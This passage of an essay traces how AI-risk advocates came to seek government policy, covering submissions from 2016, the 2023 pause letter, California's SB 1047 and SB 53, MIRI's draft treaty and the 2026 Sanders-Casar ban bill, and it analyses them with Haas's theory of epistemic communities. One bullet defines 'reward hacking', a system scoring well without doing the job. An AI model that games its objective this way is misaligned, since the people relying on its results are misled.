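Hibbard's reply was the only one from the advocates that asked for a general duty on AI developers. Thirteen years after drafting a regulation, he had sent a proposal to a government. He now worried mostly that companies would use AI to manipulate the public by holding intimate conversations with hundreds of millions of people. He still thought inspectors could find hidden systems from their use of chips, energy and networks, but said this required more research. He did not define "advanced". The proposal does not meet the test because it lacks a threshold and a working method of detection, but it comes closer to regulating AI companies than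 anything the larger organisations sent.

### What the White House did

The government published its conclusions in October 2016. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the main passages. The NSTC concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

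This reasoning is only partly convincing. Work on today's failures does produce methods and trained people that may help later. But if preparations took a long time, a government that believed in the danger might begin negotiating with other countries decades before it needed an agreement, while one that didn't would have no reason to begin.

MIRI nevertheless called the report "very promising" and thought its recommendations on general AI were reasonable. They were close to what MIRI had asked for. A federal research plan published at the same time partly met the advocates' modest request by making safety and security one of its seven strategies, but it did not reserve 5% or any other share of the money. In *Response to RFI*, its answer to a later American consultation, MIRI asked for much more, including restrictions on the spread of dangerous AI.

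### Evidence to the British parliament

In the spring of 2016 FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project, a small effective altruist policy group, sent joint evidence to a House of Commons inquiry. They suggested a "Warnock-Style" commission on AI, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led a British inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research in the early 1980s. A 1990 law based on its work created a licensing authority and banned research on embryos more than 14 days old.

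The suggestion passes the three-part test. The British government could set up a commission or refuse, and everyone would know which it had done. A commission would not have constrained developers directly, but the precedent was promising because Warnock's inquiry had led to a regulator with real powers.

Cotton-Barratt was more cautious when he appeared before the committee on 24 May. He said that it was too early for a definitive answer to the long-term questions, and that "as legislators you should not be trying to create one". He wanted the government to support research, and to write near-term rules that would still work if AI became far more capable. When a member asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, he said that the council the government was already planning for data science was "about the right level" for the time being.

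The committee's report in October recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles and advise on any regulation. The committee thought comprehensive rules were premature. Its acting chair, Tania Mathias, said it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", as Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* reported.

It is hard to say how much the advocates contributed to this. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study of FHI's influence, claims that Cotton-Barratt's testimony informed the recommendation. Universities write such studies for an official assessment that affects their funding, so they have a reason to overstate their influence. Cotton-Barratt's answer about an ethics council is evidence against the claim. The joint written evidence is more likely to have informed the recommendation, but the innovation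 foundation Nesta had also called for a commission on machine intelligence.

The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The Royal Society (2017) quotes two scholars who welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expertise to find the soundest regulation. The government did not create the standing commission, but in November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body with a broader remit and no licensing power.

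Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee in October 2017. The committee later recommended more doctoral places in AI, which a University of Oxford case study lists among FHI's achievements, though more AI researchers could speed up dangerous work as well as safety research. The committee also recommended that public funders require applicants to show awareness of how somebody might misuse their research, but the case study doesn't show that Bostrom had asked for this. The requirement resembles the grant conditions that American biologists accepted in 1976.

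### From existential risk to misuse, 2017 and 2018

On 15 July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. He thought that governments usually regulate an industry only after it has killed people, and that this would be too late for AI. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk answered that a regulator should first learn what was happening in the field and then write the rules.

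Here a prominent advocate was asking officials for regulation explicitly because AI might end civilisation, a year after MIRI and FHI had advised against it. His answer to Ducey was reasonable, since a regulator that can demand information may learn things that outside researchers can't. But he didn't specify whether the states or the federal government should create the agency, or which companies it would cover. The federal government did not create such an agency in response.

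Musk was speaking for himself, and the advocates' institutions were still asking for less. Earlier that year, the Global Priorities Project had published *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues, 2017) with support from Finland's foreign ministry. The report discusses AI as a possible cause of extinction, but its two specific recommendations concern research on cooling the climate and international exercises for engineered pandemics. Its third is a general appeal to build international attention to existential risk. Cotton-Barratt worked on both this report and the 2014 brief, and in both, the proposals about AI were less specific than those about biology. This suggests that the advocates knew how to write a policy request but did not yet know which one to make about AI.

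*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018) had 26 authors, including Miles Brundage and Allan Dafoe of FHI, Shahar Avin of CSER, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. It grew out of a 2017 workshop and considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI within about five years, for example to automate hacking or produce convincing fake videos. It did not deal with AI that escapes human control. Its main advice to policymakers was to collaborate closely with technical researchers. A single meeting could satisfy that recommendation, so there is no useful way to check whether a government followed it. The paper also suggested that the field explore limits on what researchers publish and borrow good practices from computer security, but it presented these mostly as questions for further study.

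### Whether asking for money is a policy agenda

The advocates had a policy agenda by 2016 if requests for research money and advisory bodies count, but without those it is hard to find one before 2019.

Almost every academic field asks the state for money, and we don't usually call this a policy agenda. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wanted funds for safety engineering, though it doubted that superintelligence was coming. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI also suggested public funding for work on human values. In Haas's scheme, such requests are typical of a profession. The White House could support the research without accepting the advocates' reasons for it, so its support is poor evidence that they had persuaded anyone. The advocates also stood to benefit. Bostrom came closer to offering services than to proposing a policy when he recommended that officials consult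 research groups including FHI, and contact Open Philanthropy, which was already funding the field.

The advocates thought governments should fund safety research because they believed that the ability to build AI was growing faster than the ability to control it. Mallah's proposed 5% follows from this belief, since it would make spending on safety rise automatically with spending on AI. MIRI wanted officials to encourage research instead of regulating broadly. This was close to Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of selective support, except that taxpayers would now help pay for the safe version of the technology.

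Advisory bodies differ in the same way. A commission that can recommend laws, like Warnock's, may lead to regulation, while a council that publishes guidance on data ethics may never do so.

The 5% target and the British commission seem to count as a small policy agenda, since both were specific enough for a state to refuse and both were meant to make AI safer in general. But they were about preparing to govern AI, and left others to decide what the rules should be.

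### The people who reached officials

Many requests probably never appeared in a public document. In its 2016 reply to the White House, FHI said that in the previous year it had informally advised the British prime minister's office, the American intelligence research agency IARPA and the foreign ministries of Finland, Japan and Singapore. This is FHI's own account, and it doesn't include what FHI advised. Dafoe lists a roundtable at the Geneva weapons talks among his engagements. In October 2017, a British all-party parliamentary group quoted him in support of a broad recommendation to consider AI both nationally and internationally.

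Jason Matheny had the most direct route. In 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, which the 2014 brief cites. He directed IARPA, an American government research agency, from 2015 to 2018. In 2019 he became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report on malicious use, joined him from Open Philanthropy, the centre's funder. Matheny also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018.

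CSET gave Open Philanthropy, the advocates' main funder, a lasting connection to American policymaking. Its staff studied AI and national security, and wrote for officials who cared about China, computer chips and skilled workers. In its first year they recommended changes to immigration policy to help the United States attract and keep AI specialists. These proposals were specific enough for officials to use, but someone worried about a race to superintelligence might have opposed them. Open Philanthropy was paying for expertise and access that might matter later, and accepted that the centre's early advice would often not be about preventing extinction.

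### When the policy agenda began

The answer depends on what a request must contain and which danger it must address:

| What counts as the start of a policy agenda | Date | Document or event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A policy brief for governments that includes a proposal on AI | September 2014 | *Unprecedented Technological Risks* |
| A concrete request from AI risk advocates on any subject | July 2015 | Letter on autonomous weapons |
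| A concrete request about the safety of AI in general | Spring 2016 | Joint evidence proposing a British commission |
| A prominent appeal to officials for regulation because of extinction risk | July 2017 | Musk's speech to the governors |
| A concrete request that would bind developers of general-purpose AI | None by the end of 2019 | Hibbard's 2016 reply comes closest |

Hibbard's 2003 draft would fill the last row if a post on a mailing list counted as a request to a state.

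## Whether the requests add up to one shared agenda

The advocates' requests began to cover developers of general-purpose AI in 2021, when the Future of Life Institute urged the European Union to bring general-purpose systems under its planned AI Act. Requests multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They fall into four kinds:

| Request | What a government would have to do | Main example |
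| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency and testing | Make developers publish safety plans, test models and report accidents | California's SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Licensing | Approve each powerful model before its release | Part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Pause | Stop the training of more powerful models for a time | The open letter of March 2023 |
| International ban | Agree with other states that nobody may build superintelligence | MIRI's draft treaty |

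Like Adler's arms controllers, the advocates could share a policy enterprise without agreeing on the final goal. They share one if people who want a ban would support a transparency law as a step towards it, and if the law's supporters want policy to move in the same direction.

### Two letters in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. Business Insider gave an early count of 1,125 signers, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter didn't define "more powerful", and no leading laboratory agreed to pause.

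The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Neither did Yudkowsky, who thought the signers were asking for too little.

Two months later, in May, all three company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Advocates had little to oppose in it because it didn't specify who should do what, so even people who had disagreed about a pause in March could agree about the danger.

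### Transparency and licences

CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which the state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could have been sued if they neglected precautions and a catastrophe followed. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic objected to letting the state sue before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he stopped short of endorsing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it didn't cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

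SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, left out the audits and the liability for catastrophes. It kept the published safety plans and the duty to report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it, and so did groups that had fought for the stronger bill, including Encode, a youth organisation that co-sponsored both bills.

SB 53 is the best example of a shared next step, but its sponsors got it passed by dropping many of the provisions that might have stopped a dangerous model. The law doesn't require developers to get permission before they train or release a model.

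A licence would give that permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, including staff of GovAI and OpenAI, discussed licensing. Others who worried about extinction thought licensing would do harm. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is an essay in the form of short stories. In one, a regulator won't approve an AI company's new model because it is worse at recognising people with facial tattoos, so a safety researcher there has to work on that instead of on abilities that frighten her. In another, a licensing threshold wipes out the useful open-source models, and everyone has to buy from the biggest companies.

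The stories are invented, but the first describes a real risk. Regulators write rules before they know which abilities will matter, and companies will assign their safety staff to whatever the law requires. The second story is an argument against licensing in particular. A ban would not create the same monopoly, because the biggest companies couldn't build the forbidden models either.

### MIRI's reversal

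MIRI had run out of research plans before it turned to governments. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes the institute's move from theory to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this push had "largely failed". The staff spent much of the next two years looking for a better approach.

On 29 March 2023 TIME published Yudkowsky's response to the pause letter. He called a six-month pause better than nothing, but he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He said states should shut down the largest computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the others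 should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes, which he denied in a note two days later. He wrote that allied countries should accept some risk that a nuclear power would retaliate, but should not use nuclear weapons first. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He also argued that all law rests on force, and that people who propose a law should be honest about that.

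Twenty years earlier, Hibbard had proposed to track chips and negotiate treaties, and Yudkowsky had replied that he wasn't inclined to try to pass regulations. Yudkowsky's own proposal now passed the three-part test, since it named states, a prohibition and a way to check compliance. He didn't expect anyone to adopt it, and wrote that he had spent two decades trying to create other options.

According to Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, the institute changed its mind about policy work for two reasons. Its staff had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and some of them found GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI predicted. At a Senate forum in 2023, for example, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.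 Bourgon still thought that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan looked worse.

One colleague disagreed in a footnote. They thought MIRI was better suited to research, and that regulators and company leaders needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments.

In May 2024 MIRI announced that it wanted major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It feared that the usual bargaining would turn any law into an ineffective compromise. More modestly, it asked governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch", meaning the controls on computing power and the procedures needed to halt development later. It also claimed that many people at more pragmatic organisations agreed with it privately but expressed a "watered-down version" in public. MIRI has an obvious interest in believing this, but if it is true, the advocates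 are less divided than their public requests suggest.

### A draft treaty

In October 2025 a Future of Life Institute statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

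A month later, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), four MIRI researchers described what such a prohibition might look like. They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimated that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

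The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train an equally capable model by the same methods, although people could keep using existing models.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 10^15 operations per second each, 16 chips running at full speed would take about two years to reach the upper limit, but only about a week to reach the lower one. The chip rule would therefore slow down anyone trying to break the ban in secret, but it would do much less to catch someone who skipped the approval process for a medium-sized run.

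The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, few enough that the coalition wouldn't monitor it. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers unless someone stopped the algorithms from improving. The coalition would check compliance with the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

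Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for the agreement, and that governments could abuse the powers it gives them to track chips and researchers. They reply that superintelligence might otherwise leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. But this doesn't show that the coalition would give up its powers once the danger had passed.

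By then MIRI had abandoned some of the premises of 2001 and kept others:

| Premise in 2001 | MIRI's position by 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| The best researchers are likely to make AI safe | Given up |
| Anyone will soon have enough computing power to build dangerous AI | Given up for now, but kept as a fear about the future |
| Public opposition to AI does more harm than good | Given up |
| One careful project should try to finish first | Given up |
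| A ban helps those who ignore it | Kept, with force as the remedy |
| Officials can't judge whether a design is safe | Kept |
| Humanity may not survive a first mistake | Kept |
| People should eventually build superintelligence | Kept, though perhaps decades later |

The changed view of computing power mattered most. Once dangerous AI seemed to require thousands of specialised chips, MIRI could ask officials to count the chips while still doubting that officials understood AI. That doubt becomes relevant again when someone has to decide whether to lift the ban. Bourgon expected regulators to have trouble telling when it was safe to proceed. Soares instead proposed improving human intelligence first, partly because officials could more easily judge whether that had worked.

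Yudkowsky still thought a plan that needed every country's consent was hopeless. He now wanted a coalition strong enough to coerce the countries that refused.

### The split in 2026

In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI that would last until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department towards international agreements.

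The bill's definitions are a weak point. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts as superintelligent any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That could describe human-level AI, or arguably some models already on sale. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, existing AI has these traits. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and in November he made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress, one covering AI that builds better AI.

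ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), a press release from a technology think tank, predicted that the ban would give China an advantage without removing the danger. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2001. Some people who share the sponsors' fears also opposed the ban. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

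Anthropic wanted a different law. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording of that provision. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

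It is hard to see Anthropic's bill as a first step towards the one from Sanders and Casar, which would bar a company from releasing a model until the government agrees. Anthropic's bill would let the company go ahead unless the government can prove in time that the model is dangerous.

On 18 November CAIS, which had obtained Amodei's signature in 2023, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included both Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and people who want faster AI development, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatures therefore show how many people distrust Anthropic but very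 little about what those people want governments to do.

The advocates were more successful in the midterm elections that month. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that pro-safety campaign groups did well and the industry's groups did poorly, though AI seemed to decide few races. Strong legislation became much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature. Anthropic, the company that other advocates were denouncing, had given $20 million to one of the pro-safety groups, Public First Action, in February. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

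### Whether lobbying starts a race

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that this lobbying will speed up the technology it is meant to stop. He thinks the advocates have sped it up before. Thiel met a founder of DeepMind at a Singularity Institute event and became its first investor. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter and helped found OpenAI within months. Each time, the advocates had convinced capable people that superintelligence was possible and enormously powerful. If they now convince the American government, he argues, it will develop AI for the military, as it has with other powerful technologies.

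In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI at the time, why publicity would help. He reports that both admitted it might well make things worse, and that neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm.

Landau-Taylor's account of the laboratories is fairly convincing, though somebody else might have founded similar companies a little later. His prediction about governments is weaker, since the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. He also compares the advocates to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal-burning plants. That campaign may have been a mistake, but it held back a powerful technology, which he says AI regulation won't do.

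The effect of a warning depends on how much of it people believe. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, winning is worth less when the winner's AI is likely to cause a disaster. A government that believes superintelligence is both powerful and uncontrollable has a reason to stop and to want its rivals to stop, but one that believes only that it is powerful has a reason to hurry. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Landau-Taylor would expect this response. Yudkowsky had tried to prevent it in 2023 by insisting that nobody present AI as a conflict between national interests.

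Advocates had kept quiet for years partly to avoid setting off such a race. Transformer argues that their silence left a vacuum that company lobbyists and populist politicians filled. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First expects Congress to legislate on AI anyway, with whichever organised groups turn up. This is a good reply to the worry about a race in 2026, because presidents already know that AI is powerful, though it would have been a poor one in 2013, when few of them had thought about it.

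### Two communities and a movement

Landau-Taylor also says the advocates have no agreed policy platform. Some want the law to require safety benchmarks, while others call this "safetywashing". Some want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while others want a treaty with China.

The first disagreement is compatible with a shared policy agenda. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, so they could support a law like SB 53 without changing their goal. The disagreement over China is not compatible with a shared agenda, because a country can't race ahead of its rival and also stop alongside it, and each year of racing gives the rival more reason to doubt an offer to stop.

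This reflects a disagreement about causes. People who want a careful company or a democratic country to stay in front must think it has a reasonable chance of making superintelligence safe in time. MIRI thinks nobody does. This belief largely determines which policy makes sense. By Haas's condition of shared causal beliefs, there seem to be at least two communities, one trying to manage the development of superintelligence and one trying to prevent it. They share origins and some members, and until about 2025 they could usually support the same bills.

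The advocates are surrounded by a larger coalition. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a declaration on AI that won support from Bannon, Sanders, labor unions and a conservative think tank. These allies don't necessarily believe that AI could kill everyone. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI. McCoy wants the advocates to join forces with people who care about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres. Transformer reports that the commentator Anton Leicht fears any law that passes would then not address extinction.

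In Haas's terms this coalition is a social movement rather than an epistemic community, because its members all want to restrain AI companies but have different beliefs about what the companies will do to them. His test for distinguishing the two was whether a group would leave the debate if its causal beliefs proved wrong. Scher and colleagues list conditions for lifting the ban they propose, including a record of solved alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work. Somebody who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill would have no reason to drop her opposition when researchers met those conditions.

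## Why the policy agenda came last

Rowland and Molina called for an end to CFC emissions within months of publishing their theory in 1974. AI risk advocates were slower. They had a theory of catastrophe by the early 2000s, but they did not write a policy brief that covered AI until 2014 or make a concrete request about its safety until 2016. Policy was the last of Haas's four conditions they met only if they met the other three earlier.

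### When the advocates met each condition

The advocates held the principled belief that people must prevent an existential catastrophe by 2002. Yudkowsky was already weighing existential risks against one another in 2001, and Bostrom published his definition a year later. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the movement and its donors, give a later date. They write that the Singularity Institute at first wanted to speed up AI and began working on its dangers only in 2005. The institute did want AI quickly, but *Creating Friendly AI* was a long plan for stopping AI from harming people, so 2005 seems too late. (Campos and Schiff also date FHI to 2003, two years before Bostrom founded it.)

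The shared causal beliefs date from 2003, when Bostrom published the paperclip example. By then he and Yudkowsky had both described a machine that might become superintelligent within days and would keep whatever goal it started with. But according to Campos and Schiff, influence in the field began to shift in 2015 and 2016 towards people with different views, including the researchers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. They expected AI to improve gradually and thought it would be easier to make safe. So the advocates were losing their shared theory just as they began to approach governments.

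Shared tests of validity are harder to date. Haas required only that members agree among themselves about what counts as good evidence. By that standard, 2009 is a reasonable date, because LessWrong, a forum built around Yudkowsky's essays, opened that year. Its users shared standards for productive argument and liked to settle questions by systematic calculation.

If the tests also have to be ones that an outside researcher could run, the best candidate is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues published in June 2016. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. It listed five problems:

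- avoiding harmful side effects
- preventing "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing the job
- supervising systems whose work people can't check in full
- exploring safely
- coping with conditions unlike those in training

Researchers could build small programs with these faults and try to correct them, but an experiment on a cleaning robot that breaks a vase doesn't test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Four years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported that no technical research agenda known to its authors discussed existential risk from AI at length, and that much of the thinking about it was still informal. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described a young field with regular workshops at the large AI conferences but no conference of its own.

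Some evidence suggests that shared tests still don't exist. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals compatible with human values. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such checks extends up to about 28%, so Navaie concludes that independent checking can't be common.

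This measure is harsh, because other researchers usually attempt a replication only after a paper appears, so the paper can rarely cite one. Nine of the ten papers also discussed their limitations in some detail, so alignment researchers may agree on what counts as good evidence but not always act on that standard.

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors came to a more favourable conclusion in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a study that began at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. They examined how people in AI safety form and spread their ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They found that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and people who prioritise the far future had merged into one epistemic community. Its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy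 organisations.

However, Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by its shared values and how it produces knowledge. A group can meet that definition without wanting anything from a government, so their finding can't show when the advocates acquired a policy agenda.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used Haas's four conditions and thought that AI researchers already met all of them. He considered the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 key to the community's formation. But he was describing a much larger group than AI risk advocates, one that included campaigners against biased algorithms and the Google employees who opposed a Pentagon contract in 2018. Its members may agree on how to measure a program's error rate and still disagree about how to judge an argument about superintelligence.

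| Condition | Text or event | Date | Rival dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principled beliefs | *Creating Friendly AI* and Bostrom's definition of existential risk | 2001–2002 | 2005, according to Campos and Schiff |
| Causal beliefs | Bostrom's paperclip example | 2003 | Only partly shared from 2015 |
| Tests of validity | LessWrong opens | 2009 | 2016 if outsiders must be able to run the tests; not yet if they must actually run them |
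| Policy enterprise | Joint evidence proposing a British commission on AI | Spring 2016 | 2000 on the loose reading; 2021 if a request must cover developers of general-purpose AI |

The advocates certainly acquired a policy agenda late, but it is much less certain that they acquired it last, because that depends on what counts as a test of validity. Policy came last if the advocates' own standards of argument count. If the tests must be open to outsiders, policy came third, because the proposal for a British commission came slightly before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

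Haas would not have found either order strange. He numbered the conditions as parts of a definition, not as a sequence, though a policy agenda presumably needs a causal theory first. He also expected expert networks to emerge as officials began to want their information, but the AI risk advocates formed their network long before many officials wanted what they knew. The puzzle is therefore more about the advocates than about Haas's theory: why did they wait more than a decade to ask for help if they believed that everyone might die?

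### Six explanations and what they predict

Former participants and scholars have offered at least six explanations, which lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| A hard takeoff would make governments irrelevant | People who expected gradual progress asked for laws, and people who expected a jump did not |
| Nobody knew what to ask for | The same people made vague proposals about AI and precise ones about other dangers |
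| Advocates feared ridicule, a race or bad laws | They spoke more freely in private, avoided telling governments how powerful AI might be, or openly opposed regulation |
| Their culture and donors distrusted the state | Requests came with new members and new money |
| They had nobody trained in politics | Requests came with the first political specialists |
| Governments weren't interested | Officials turned early approaches away, and requests followed a shock |

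### The programmer in a basement

In 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, a long-time LessWrong reader asked the forum *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* The reader saw little sign that advocates had used the previous twenty years or so to train spokespeople, prepare public materials and place people in government. The answers come from people who were there at the time, though they are recollections, and some participants warned about hindsight.

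Several advocates said that policy had once looked pointless. One recalled that in the early 2000s people thought insight mattered far more than resources, so "the usual scenario was some bright guy building AI in his ...". A reader who had not known this conceded that focusing on public policy would make no sense if that was the danger.

The explanation fits the early years well. Hibbard expected the singularity to take decades and drafted a regulation, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump and refused to draft one. Goertzel attributed their quarrel to this difference at the time.

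This explanation fits the later years less well. In Campos and Schiff's account, the people who became influential in 2015 and 2016 thought gradual progress would make it more feasible to learn how to govern AI along the way. If the explanation were right, they should have been the first to ask for laws. Instead, Amodei and Christiano led safety research inside OpenAI, and Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid mostly for research, training and new organisations. Yudkowsky, the best-known believer in a sudden jump, called for a worldwide moratorium in 2023.

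By then Yudkowsky still feared a hard takeoff, but he no longer thought that anyone could build dangerous AI cheaply. The belief that dangerous AI would be cheap to build seems to have discouraged policy work more than the belief in a hard takeoff did, though the same people usually held both.

### A request that would be enough

The advocates' early policy documents are good evidence that they didn't know what to ask for. Both the 2014 brief and the 2017 report for Finland's foreign ministry were more precise about biology than about AI. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter argued that people couldn't communicate a good plan for dealing with AI risk because nobody had one. Another said that any plan would "go stale every couple of years", because nobody could tell in advance which policies to ask for or which objections to answer.

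Hibbard's threshold of 10^15 operations per second became outdated, since by 2022 a single chip could reach it. But proposals that don't depend on technical details last longer. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a law that would make researchers report their safety strategies publicly, and California passed a similar one in 2025. An advocate could have asked for such a law at any time in those seventeen years.

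Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, suggests in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that such modest ideas may have attracted so little interest because people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. They treat a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all, and a regulation that won't stop every dangerous project as worthless. Grace calls this a "weak guess" and possibly unfair, but it does describe Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2001, when he rejected laws on safe design because none could guarantee a Friendly AI.

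The advocates could therefore think of things to ask for, but none that would be enough, and many of them saw little value in anything less.

### Ridicule, friends in the laboratories and bad laws

Fear of ridicule is a plausible reason the policy agenda came last, though it is hard to test. The organisers of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference kept journalists out, and the open letter that followed did not mention extinction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. Working outside the universities may also have made them easier to dismiss.

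If ridicule had been the main obstacle, we would expect the advocates to have asked for more in private than in public. FHI advised several governments informally in 2015 and 2016, but it didn't publish what it told them.

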